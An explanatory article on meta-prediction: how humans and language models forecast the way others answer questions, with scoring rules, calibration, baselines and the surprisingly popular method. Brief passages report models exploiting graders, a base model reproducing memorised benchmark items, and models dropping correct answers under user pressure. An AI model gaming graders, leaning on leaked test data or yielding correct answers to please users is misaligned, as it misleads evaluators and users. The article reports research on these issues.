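# Predicting disagreement as a test of understanding in AI models

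## What is a forecast of disagreement, and what could it show?

People often answer the same question differently, and an observer can try to predict how they will split. For example, someone may think the town pool should open on Sundays and expect about two thirds of the neighbours to agree. The guess about the neighbours is a meta-prediction, which is a forecast of how others will answer a question. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make such forecasts when asked, and researchers want to know what they can infer about a model from an accurate one.

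Psychologists collected meta-predictions, which are predictions about other people's answers, from people before anyone asked machines for them. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, asked several hundred Americans about school-level science statements such as "Omnivores only eat meat". Participants said whether each statement was true and how likely it was to be true. They also estimated what percentage of the other participants would call it true, and the average probability those others would give. Someone who calls the omnivore statement false but expects most people to call it true is making one claim about animals and another about people, and either claim can be right while the other is wrong.

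### Whose answers

A forecaster can predict the answers of a whole population, a particular person or group, or another AI model. For a population, the forecast is an answer distribution, the share of people who give each possible answer, such as 70% yes and 30% no. For one person, it is an individual-level prediction, such as whether a particular retired nurse in Ohio will say yes. For another model, the forecaster may predict which answer it will give, or how often it will drop a correct answer because a user objects.

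A forecaster can be right about a population without being able to predict the individuals in it. If 70 of 100 people say yes, a forecaster who gives each of them a 70% chance of saying yes gets the total exactly right but does not distinguish between them. The same problem appears in opinion simulation, where a language model answers a survey as a described person or group would. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had models play up to 500 respondents, each defined by four demographic facts, and compared the totals with real surveys from the United States and Germany. The totals missed the real shares by 12.4 percentage points on average. Asking the same models directly what share of the population would pick each option cut the average error to 6.3 points and did better in all nine comparisons. The difference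 disappeared when each simulated respondent gave probabilities instead of definite choices, so simulation is not always the worse method. But because a model can match a published survey without simulating anyone, a match is poor evidence that the model can simulate people.

### What a good forecast might reveal

An accurate forecast might come from understanding the subject, understanding the people, or, if the forecaster also states how sure it is, knowing its own limits. An invented example shows that a forecaster can have one of these without the others. Adults in a town are asked whether turning up the flame under an open pot of boiling water makes the water hotter. The correct answer is no, because the extra heat turns the water into steam faster while the temperature stays at the boiling point. Suppose 60% of the adults answer yes, and four people try to forecast that figure.

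Understanding of the subject means knowing what a question is about well enough to answer it and explain why the answer holds. A physics teacher has this understanding, but she assumes that everyone else remembers the lesson as well as she does, an error called self-projection, so she forecasts that 10% of people will answer yes.

Suppose a pollster doesn't know the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but has spent a month going door to door and hearing people's reasons. Those who say yes argue that more fire must mean more heat, while those who say no mostly remember something from school. He forecasts that 60% will say yes, and he can add that a reminder of the school lesson would change many of those answers to no. He understands the people, in the sense that he knows why they answer differently well enough to say what would change their answers.

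A visitor knows neither the physics nor the town. She guesses 50%, warns that she may be off by 40 points either way, and says her answers to questions like this are no better than coin flips. She gets about fifty of a hundred such questions right. Her stated confidence matches her record, which is called calibration, but this is the only merit of her forecasts.

The last of the four is a clerk with a copy of last year's poll, who reads off 60%.

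Ranked by distance from the true figure, the clerk and the pollster tie for first, the visitor comes next, and the teacher, the only one known to have the right answer for the right reason, comes last by 40 points. More elaborate scoring would not separate the clerk from the pollster, because they gave the same number. It would help to ask them how the town would answer if every household first put a thermometer in the pot, because the pollster has some basis for predicting that and the clerk has none.

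Knowledge of a subject and understanding of the people who disagree about it are harder to separate in real subjects than in the boiling water example. Anyone who can report why two camps of mathematicians disagree over a proof probably knows some mathematics. Moral and political questions may have no agreed answer, and then forecasting disagreement depends mostly on understanding the people. The ideological Turing test is meant to test that understanding directly. A person passes it by stating an opposing view so convincingly that its adherents take the statement for one of their own.

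Of the three, knowledge of one's own limits is the easiest to credit by mistake. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own conduct in nine behavioural tests, including how often they would give up a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is none, was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test items. Their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model slightly better, at 0.28. The little the models got right about themselves could therefore have come from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. The tests cover conduct more than knowledge, but the caution applies to both. A model that correctly forecasts its own mistakes may only know which questions are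 hard for everybody.

### How a language model comes to forecast people

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In the long first stage, they train the model on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the manner of whoever might have written it. To turn the base model into an assistant, developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, reward it for outputs that human raters prefer, and often train it to work through a problem in writing before it answers. A model that has had this further training is called post-trained, as are nearly all the models the public uses.

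Both stages of training affect how a model forecasts people. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained counterpart, on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. In one task the models answered as individual participants, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other the models estimated what share of the population chose each option. The error is the share of answers that would have to change for the forecast to match the survey. In the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, the base model did better at answering as participants, with an error of 27% against 43%, but the post-trained model did better at estimating the shares, with 19% against 22%. In the smallest pair, the base model did better on both tasks, by 25% to 37% at answering as participants and by less than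 a point at estimating the shares. Forecasting that all four options are equally popular also gives an error of 27%, so the largest base model's result at answering as participants is modest. However, on a measure that gives credit for near misses, base models beat that equal-split forecast almost every time.

Post-training seems to narrow what a model will say without removing what it has learned about how people disagree. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes this narrowing to training on instructions in particular. A base model from the Qwen2.5 family missed its target proportions by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A related model trained on trillions more tokens without instructions missed by 0.17, while the instruction-tuned version missed by 0.54. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model is playing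 an assistant who is playing a survey participant, but they allow for a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes output less varied.

### The dispute

People agree that models forecast some answers well but disagree about what this requires. On one view, reliably predicting how others will answer requires understanding why they answer that way. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a general form of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, he reasoned, so a system that predicts their text well enough must have learned something about those thoughts and feelings. He expected such a system to be able to guess what a person who has never existed would do.

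Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, state a narrower version for questions that have right answers, which is that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong, while a less informed person cannot help predict a better informed person's answers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, includes prediction in the definition of understanding: a system understands something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects stably to the thing in question and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks current systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

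The opposing view is that the same training could teach a system to reproduce who says what without grasping the reasons. Human text is full of polls, party programmes, comment threads and sentences that pair a kind of person with an opinion, and a system could absorb those pairings. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the worry with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements, while EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance. On a test made largely of cases in the table, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, but only EQUATION can answer for a time missing from the table.

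So the two camps could agree that memory is enough to predict the results of a published poll. There is little evidence on how well models predict results that haven't been published. Doudkin used the raw data of an American survey to calculate the answers of three narrow demographic groups for which no published table existed. Neither the simulated respondents nor the direct question came closer to those answers than the national figures did. That favours the sceptics, but three groups is a very small sample, and the models in the study included small, cheap ones such as GPT-4o mini.

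Sceptics can also point to exaggeration. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that they account for 60–69% of the variation when models play the respondents. We would expect this from a system that had learned which opinions go with which party but little about why members of the same party differ. Yet Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Some of the exaggeration may therefore come from assistant training, and a model that exaggerates when it plays a respondent may still have a more accurate picture of how groups differ.

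### Why evaluators want such a test

Researchers usually measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answer keys. Many important questions have no answer key. Some depend on values, and others are so hard that graders cannot tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. Qiu and colleagues point out that models learn to exploit graders in that position, and propose peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other answers to the same question. A forecast of disagreement can also be scored without knowing the right answer. For example, a forecast of how people divide over a disputed policy can be checked against a poll.

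Even benchmarks with answer keys become less useful as they saturate, meaning that the leading models' scores cluster near the top and the test no longer separates them. Keller and Eisenmann recall that early language models saturated the reading test SQuAD and the language test GLUE much sooner than expected, and that newer models quickly did the same to the harder successors. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set are more consistently associated with saturation than the design features that people assume protect against it.

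Contamination, the presence of test questions or their results in a model's training data, can also make a benchmark score reflect memory instead of the ability the evaluator hoped to measure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this directly by giving base models a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then letting them continue writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, none of which had been in its input. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark this way, including a spelling mistake from the original. Its average score across 20 benchmarks was the highest of four models, at 85.2, but fell to the lowest, at 68.6, when the researchers marked every leaked item wrong. This adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those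 items unaided, but DeepSeek's and Tencent's models each lost less than two points under the same rule.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting the exact questions from a model's training data can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions that still lead the model to the right answer.

Much of the appeal of forecasting a poll that hasn't been taken is that its results can't be in a model's training data. Most studies, however, use old polls because they already have results, which are public and may be in the training data. Doudkin asked models to recite the survey tables behind his comparisons, and they declined, but they could still have adjusted a memorized figure. New polls also often repeat old questions, so the training data may include earlier answers to them.

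## How is such a forecast scored, and what counts as a good score?

Once a poll's results are in, an evaluator can score the forecast by measuring how far it was from them. Several formulas do this, and they can rank the same two forecasts differently. The score also means little until the evaluator knows what a crude guess would have scored and how close to perfect anyone could have come.

### The logarithmic score

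Radas and Prelec (2019), in *Whose data can we trust*, asked people whether they would buy a product and what percentage of other respondents would buy it. They scored the meta-predictions with this formula:

score = Σ xⱼ log(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is the share the forecaster predicted, and the sum runs over all possible answers. A perfect forecast scores zero, and every other forecast scores below zero.

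Suppose 70% of people say yes and 30% say no. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 50/50 scores 0.7 × log(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 × log(0.5/0.3), which is −0.236 + 0.153, or about −0.08. A forecast of 90/10 scores 0.7 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.3 × log(0.1/0.3), which is 0.176 − 0.330, or about −0.15. The 90/10 forecast correctly identifies the more popular answer, but it scores worse than the 50/50 forecast, which favors neither, because the formula uses ratios and shrinking a 30% minority to 10% is a threefold error. Any forecast above 50% and below about 86% yes would have beaten the even split.

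A forecast of 100/0 would score minus infinity, since it assigns 0% to something that 30% of people did. To avoid this, Radas and Prelec change forecasts of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%, which brings the score to −1.46. With 1% and 99%, the score would be −0.78. A few forecasts of total agreement can therefore dominate a forecaster's average, and the size of their effect depends partly on which replacement values the evaluator chooses.

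The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probabilities gives a worse expected score. Someone who thinks the next person has a 70% chance of saying yes cannot expect to gain by saying 60% or 90%, so researchers can also use such scores to pay people for honest forecasts.

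### The Brier score and measures of distance

The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome for each answer, so lower is better. It is strictly proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar tournament, uses the logarithmic score.

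Other measures calculate the distance between the forecast and the result, treating each as a distribution. Total variation distance, the error that Grief-Albert and colleagues reported, is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common, so the penalty is never infinite.

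Wasserstein distance, or earth-mover's distance, suits ordered answers. It measures how many steps along the scale the predicted answers would have to move to match the actual ones. On a five-point scale, predicting "agree" for someone who strongly agrees is an error of one step, and predicting "strongly disagree" is an error of four. Total variation would score both errors the same.

Here is how four forecasts of the same 70/30 split come out:

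| Forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 80/20 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 90/10 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 100/0 | −1.46 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

If the actual split is 70/30, forecasts of 50/50 and 90/10 tie on the Brier score and on total variation, because both miss by 20 points. The logarithmic score rates 90/10 as worse because it gives the minority too small a share. An evaluator who cares about noticing small minorities therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, unlike one who thinks misses of the same size should count equally.

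Distance measures also reward exaggeration when an evaluator scores a forecast against one person at a time. If 70% of people say yes, a forecast of 70/30 is off by 0.3 for each person who says yes and by 0.7 for each who says no, an average of 0.42. A forecast that everyone will say yes is off by 0 for 70% of people and by 1 for the rest, an average of only 0.30. Comparing the forecast with the whole poll fixes this, since only 70/30 then gets a distance of zero. *When Synthetic Users Fail* scored forecasts of individuals by earth-mover's distance, which has this weakness, but also by the Brier and logarithmic scores, and reached the same conclusion with all three.

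### Calibration to the truth and to how people divide

A probability of 70% for an answer could mean that the answer is probably right, or that about 70% of people would give it. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers use the same number for both and often explain calibration in words that fit either. A typical explanation is that events given a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. The "event" might be that the model's answer is correct, or that a person chooses that answer.

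In the boiling water example, a physicist could be 99% sure that the answer is no and still expect 60% of the town to say yes. Similarly, when a model is 70% sure of an answer, the share of people who give that answer could be anywhere from almost none to almost all. A forecaster can also be certain that a question divides people exactly in half.

To check a model's calibration to the truth, evaluators collect the answers it gave with about 90% confidence and see whether about 90% of them are right. They do the same at other confidence levels and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error. To check calibration to how people divide, they can take each question separately and compare the model's probabilities with the shares of people who gave each answer.

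When a dataset has many people's votes but no independent answer key, researchers have usually treated the majority's answer as correct and calibrated models to it. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake where people truly disagree. The paper uses ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", 35 people thought it followed that the woman is sewing, 34 saw a contradiction and 31 chose neither.

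Baan and colleagues imagined an oracle that knows how the 100 people voted and reports the vote shares as its probabilities. The oracle's top answer is always the majority's, so it is right 100% of the time by the usual standard. But the majority is often only 60% or 70%, so the oracle's average confidence is about 75%, and the usual measure gives it a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model that the researchers trained for this task, had an error of only 0.14. The oracle therefore scored worse than RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa's probabilities differed from the actual vote shares by an average of 0.26 in total variation.

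The researchers then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities flatter or sharper by the same rule. RoBERTa's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction removed some very bad forecasts but made others worse that had been exactly right.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that calibrating a model to majority labels can make it worse at representing disagreement. They built an artificial dataset with one group of cases in which 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. Majority voting gave all of these cases the 70% label. Temperature scaling then cut the model's error against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised its error against labels drawn in the true proportions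 from 6.26% to 9.64%, because it made the model more confident than the annotators were.

The effect is less dramatic on real data, where calibrating to the majority label can improve a badly overconfident model even though that label is the wrong target. On ChaosNLI, one of the models Tao and colleagues tested was so overconfident at first that calibrating to the majority cut its error against individual people's votes from 27.8% to 10.6%. Calibrating to the votes themselves cut it to 3.2%. One randomly chosen vote per question worked just as well, at 2.8%, so the method does not need a hundred annotators for every question. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found something similar for ratings of cyberbullying severity. A correction fitted to majority labels gave the largest improvement in matching how the annotators were divided, fitting to their actual shares gave a smaller one, and retraining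 the model on those shares added the least.

A model can be well calibrated to people's votes on average over many questions and still fail to predict which questions divide people. Suppose 90% of people say yes to one question and 50% to another, and a model forecasts 70% for both. Across the two questions, 70% of the answers are yes, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Scoring each question separately shows that each forecast was off by 20 points.

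A model's own uncertainty is not a reliable measure of how much people will disagree. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested methods that estimate this uncertainty from the probabilities of a model's words or from how much its answers vary. The methods worked best when a question had one right answer. They overstated the model's uncertainty when several answers were valid, and understated it when the question was ambiguous, because models tended to pick one reading and answer it confidently. People may well disagree about an ambiguous question, but an evaluator could not tell this from the model's confidence.

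### What a crude guess would score

A baseline is a simple predictor that a model has to beat before its score means much. The simplest one forecasts the same share for every answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built this into their score for forecasts of how groups will answer:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the true split / even split's distance from it)

A perfect forecast gets 100 and a forecast of an even split gets 0. If the true split is 70/30, a forecast of 80/20 gets 50, while 90/10 gets 0 because it is as far from the true split as 50/50 is. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the even split's average distance over a whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero on questions where people split evenly. Of the 45 models they tested, ten scored below zero.

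An even split is an easy baseline to beat on questions where most people agree. *When Synthetic Users Fail* used four harder baselines for forecasts of individuals. The simplest always predicts the most popular answer to the question, and the next looks up the usual answer among people of the same age, sex, education and so on. The other two are standard statistical models that learn from the same demographic facts. In the General Social Survey, the best language model and the lookup table each predicted 58.9% of people's answers correctly, while one of the statistical models predicted 62.2%. The table doesn't use the meaning of the questions, so the language model's score alone is weak evidence that it understands people.

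The baseline should use the same information as the model. If a model is given some of a person's answers and has to predict the rest, a baseline that uses only demographics is too weak. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three recent models with a method that relies only on how similar the questions are in meaning, and the models did not always do better. The paper adds that researchers have rarely made this comparison, so earlier successes at filling in surveys may be partly due to overlap between the questions.

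Scoring only averages can also hide a failure. *Beyond Averages* (2026) had models predict how many items shoppers would buy under different conditions. The models approximated people's average quantities well, but on the whole distribution of answers, none of them beat a baseline that ignored the conditions.

### How good a forecast could be

Even a forecaster who knew everything about a population would rarely match a poll exactly, because the poll is only a sample. If the true share is 70% and the pollster asks 100 people, a forecaster who says 70% will miss the result by nearly 4 points on average. With 1,000 people, the average miss is a little over 1 point. An evaluator who ignores this will mistake sampling error for forecasting error, especially when the forecasts concern small groups.

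Researchers can estimate the size of this noise by splitting the respondents at random and comparing the halves. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) did this for a survey in which people in many societies rated everyday behaviour. A model could expect a correlation of at most 0.90 with the survey averages. The square of that is 0.81, so about a fifth of the variance between societies came from who happened to be in each sample. Baan and colleagues (2022) set a similar ceiling by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each question and using them to forecast all 100. Two forecasters made this way had almost identical patterns of error, while RoBERTa made far more large errors than either.

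Forecasts of individuals are also limited because people do not always give the same answer when asked again. In a dataset of 68 questions discussed in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), people who retook the survey gave the same answer 82% of the time. A language model predicted their answers correctly 76% of the time, only 6 points below their own consistency. It tended to do worse on the questions that people answered inconsistently.

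A forecaster can score higher than the rate at which people agree with themselves. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question and gives it 90% of the time. Two answers from the same person to the same question will then match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for both being the usual answer, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for both being the other). A forecaster who always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time, because the forecasts add no noise of their own. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction for ratings. The lower ceiling is how well a typical rater agrees with the consensus of the others, and a model that reaches it has matched an ordinary person. The higher ceiling is what a model free of any rater's noise could reach.

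A score is much easier to interpret with a baseline and a ceiling. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked 37 language models to fill in questionnaires about work as 100 real Lithuanian employees would. They measured six aspects of how well the answers matched human ones and combined them into a score with a maximum of 1. The best language model scored 0.81, a purely statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The useful part of the scale was therefore between 0.82 and 0.89, and the best language model fell below it.

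### How well people do

Another way to judge a model's forecasts is to compare them with people's forecasts on the same task. Cooper, Fahey and Jones (2025), in *Biased perceptions of public opinion don't define echo chambers*, paid 476 UK residents in the spring of 2021 to guess how the public had answered 20 questions in the British Social Attitudes surveys of 2017 and 2018. The questions covered subjects such as Brexit, welfare, new housing and trust in institutions. Participants used sliders to estimate what share of the public held each of two or three opinions.

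Some splits are easier to hit by luck than others, so Cooper and colleagues scored each forecast by how likely a random guess would be to do at least as well. They expressed this chance in bits. Each extra bit halves the chance, so one in two is 1 bit, one in four is 2 bits and one in eight is 3. They then subtracted the average score of a random guess, which is about 1.4 bits. A score of zero therefore represents random guessing, whereas in SimBench it represents predicting an even split.

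The median participant averaged 0.6 bits per question, roughly the score of a guess in the best quarter of all possible guesses. Their average error was about 18 percentage points per answer option. The top tenth averaged between 1.3 and 1.8 bits, with errors of 10 to 13 points. The worst participant scored −1.0 bits, with an average error of 35 points. These errors are not directly comparable with total variation. On a question with three options, an average error of 18 points per option is a total variation of 27%, meaning that 27% of the answers would have to change to match the forecast.

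People on the left, social liberals and supporters of welfare scored higher, as did people at either end of the left–right scale. So did Green voters, people who refused to vote for any party, those who had wanted to remain in the European Union, readers of the *Guardian* and people who distrusted government and the media. Conservative and Liberal Democrat voters scored lower. People who knew more about politics scored slightly higher, but the evidence for this was weaker. The differences were modest, at most 0.29 bits per question, and the participants had chosen to take part, so they may not represent the country. The researchers also looked at each trait separately, and some groups, such as *Guardian* readers and Green voters, may be largely the same people.

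People's guesses leaned towards their own opinions on most questions, and the average participant believed that the majority shared their view on 12 of the 20. A participant's scores on different questions had a correlation of only 0.19, so an evaluator needs many questions to tell skill from luck.

Matching the median participant would be a low bar for a model that has seen old polls. Ten of the questions appeared again in the 2021 British survey, and the results had moved by an average of 5.5 points. Someone who copied the old figures would have forecast those ten results with about half the error of the best tenth of participants on the quiz. After the quiz, participants could see the true splits, and the researchers then retested them without warning on their two worst questions. Their scores rose by an average of 2.2 bits per question, more than the gap between the median participant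 and the top tenth. Some of that rise was to be expected because people tend to do better on a second try at whatever they did worst, but the rest could have come from remembering the figures.

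## Why would knowing the answer help someone predict what others will say?

The participants in the British quiz may have done better on their second try because they remembered the figures. Knowing the right answer can also help a person predict what others will say, because how many people believe something often depends on whether it is true. When a false statement would have more believers if it were true, someone who knows it is false has a reason to predict fewer. Researchers have built a theory on this idea, and it is the strongest argument for treating a good meta-prediction as a sign of knowledge.

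### The Philadelphia example

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) explains the theory with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is bigger and more famous, and most people say yes.

The researchers imagine two possible worlds and choose simple numbers for them. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20/21 of people (95%) would say yes. In the actual world, only 2/3 say yes, because some people know that the capital is Harrisburg. Everyone in the example knows both figures but not which world is the actual one. Before consulting their own memories, they all think there is a 7/12 chance (58%) that Philadelphia is the capital.

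Each person then treats their own inclination to say yes or no as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, someone inclined to say yes should put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at

(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3

The same calculation makes someone inclined to say no 5/6 sure that it is not. To forecast the vote, each person averages the shares in the two worlds, weighted by how likely they think each world is:

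- "Yes" voters forecast 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86% yes.
- "No" voters forecast 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or 71% yes.

The true share is 67%, so the people who are wrong about the capital miss by 19 points and the people who are right miss by 5. On the logarithmic score, where zero is perfect, the first group gets −0.11 and the second gets −0.005.

In this model, a person's error in predicting the vote equals the probability they give to the wrong world, multiplied by the difference between the votes in the two worlds. That difference is 29 points here. "Yes" voters give the wrong world a probability of 2/3 and "no" voters give it 1/6, so the "yes" voters' error is four times as large. If people would vote the same way whether or not Philadelphia was the capital, the difference would be zero, and knowing the answer would not help anyone predict the vote.

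### The surprisingly popular answer

An observer who has never heard of Pennsylvania can use these forecasts to find the right answer. On average, people expect 19% to say no, but 33% do, so "no" is more popular than expected. Prelec and colleagues call this the surprisingly popular answer, and their rule is to choose it even when most people voted the other way.

The rule provably works for yes-or-no questions if a large crowd reasons perfectly and not everyone votes for the correct answer. The correct answer gets more votes in the actual world than it would in a world where the other answer was correct. Each person's forecast is a weighted average of the votes they would expect in those two worlds, so on average people underestimate the vote for the correct answer.

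Asking people how confident they are would not replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues show this with a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Again 2/3 of people say yes. This time, only 1/6 would say yes if the claim were false, and people start out thinking there is a 2/3 chance that it is false. Under these assumptions, "yes" voters are again 2/3 sure of their answer and "no" voters 5/6 sure. The votes and confidence levels are therefore the same for both questions, although the correct answers are opposite. The forecasts differ, however. For Columbia, "yes" voters expect 50% to say yes and "no" voters expect 25%, so the actual share of 2/3 is higher than either group expected.

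Votes and confidence leave out how people would have voted if the facts had been different. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) gives the example of an answer that 60% of people choose. That majority is poor evidence for the answer if 80% would have chosen it had it been true.

Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, offer another reason why people who know the answer might forecast better, one that doesn't require anyone to calculate probabilities. They asked university students how many times a circle turns if it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The most common answer was 3, from 134 students, because the larger circumference is three times the smaller. Only 16 students gave the correct answer, which is 4 because the centre of the small circle travels a path four times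 as long as that circle's circumference.

Kong and colleagues also asked each student to name an answer that other people might give. They reasoned that someone who reaches 4 has often thought of 3 first and seen what was wrong with it, while someone who stops at 3 has no way of thinking of 4. Their method ranks the answers so that, as far as possible, people who gave higher-ranked answers predicted the lower-ranked ones and not the reverse. It ranked 4 first, and on another question it ranked first a correct answer that only 3 people had given, although 74 had given the most popular one. A student who has rejected 3 for a reason understands something about both the problem and the people who choose 3. Their model also allows for experts who go straight to the right answer without noticing the tempting mistake, and who may be bad at predicting it.

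### How well the rule works

Prelec and colleagues tested their rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The rule did best on state capitals, where it cut errors by 48%. Every statement in that test named a state's largest city as its capital, so many were false but easy to believe, like the one about Philadelphia. The rule cut errors by only 14% on 80 trivia questions. For 81% of those questions, the average forecast was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the items in the other tests. When people expect an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is almost always the majority's answer, so the rule can correct few of the majority's errors.

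The artworks show how a majority can do worse than its members. Art professionals judged whether each work was worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying yes, but a majority of the panel said yes only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule used their forecasts of one another's answers to correct for this, in effect calling a work expensive once about 25% of the panel did.

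Gains were much smaller for events that had not happened yet. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the rule with majority vote on American football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games:

| Forecasters | Events | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
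| Students | 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students with top football quiz scores | 216 football games | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Online workers | 110 election races | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Online workers with top politics quiz scores | 110 election races | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball and betting fans | 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The people who did best on the politics quiz had the largest gain in percentage points, which amounts to three or four races. People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics did worse under the rule, at 71.8% against 77.3%. The theory gives little reason to expect larger gains, because the rule works by bringing out what a minority already knows, and nobody knows the result of a future event such as next Sunday's game.

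### Do the people who know forecast better?

The rule uses the crowd's average forecast, so its success doesn't show that each well-informed person forecasts well. Martinie and colleagues used meta-predictions to find the experts in their study of science statements. They weighted each person by the difference between that person's own probability and the average they expected from others. Someone who gives a statement a 10% chance of being true but expects others to say 60% gets a large weight, and someone who gives 60% and expects 60% gets none. The reasoning is that people who expect to differ from the crowd probably know something it doesn't.

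Across 500 statements and 459 participants, this weighting scored about 6 points better on a 100-point scale than a simple average adjusted the same way. It scored best at every difficulty level except the easiest, where most people knew the answer and there were few hidden experts. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* describes a similar method that beat the original surprisingly popular rule on 500 problems. The people who contributed most to its decisions were also right more often on similar problems.

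These methods reward people for expecting to disagree with the crowd, not for forecasting its answers accurately. In *Vox Peritorum*, Grüning and Krueger (2022) reanalysed 6,270 answers from Prelec and colleagues' tests on capitals, trivia and skin lesions. They focused on correct answers that only a minority gave, since experts should be especially common among those respondents. Confidence was slightly higher for these answers than for wrong minority answers (71% against 68%), and expected agreement was slightly lower (52% against 55%). Grüning and Krueger suggest looking for both signs together, because some non-experts are also confident, and people who know they are ignorant may also expect little agreement. The signs apply to individual answers rather than to people, since the same person could give an expert answer about Pennsylvania and a wrong one about Ohio.

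Their averages and counts also allow a rough check of whether people who answer correctly are better at forecasting the crowd:

| Questions | People who answered correctly | Forecast by those who were right | Forecast by those who were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority was right | 73% | 60% | 45% |
| The majority was wrong | 35% | 52% | 40% |

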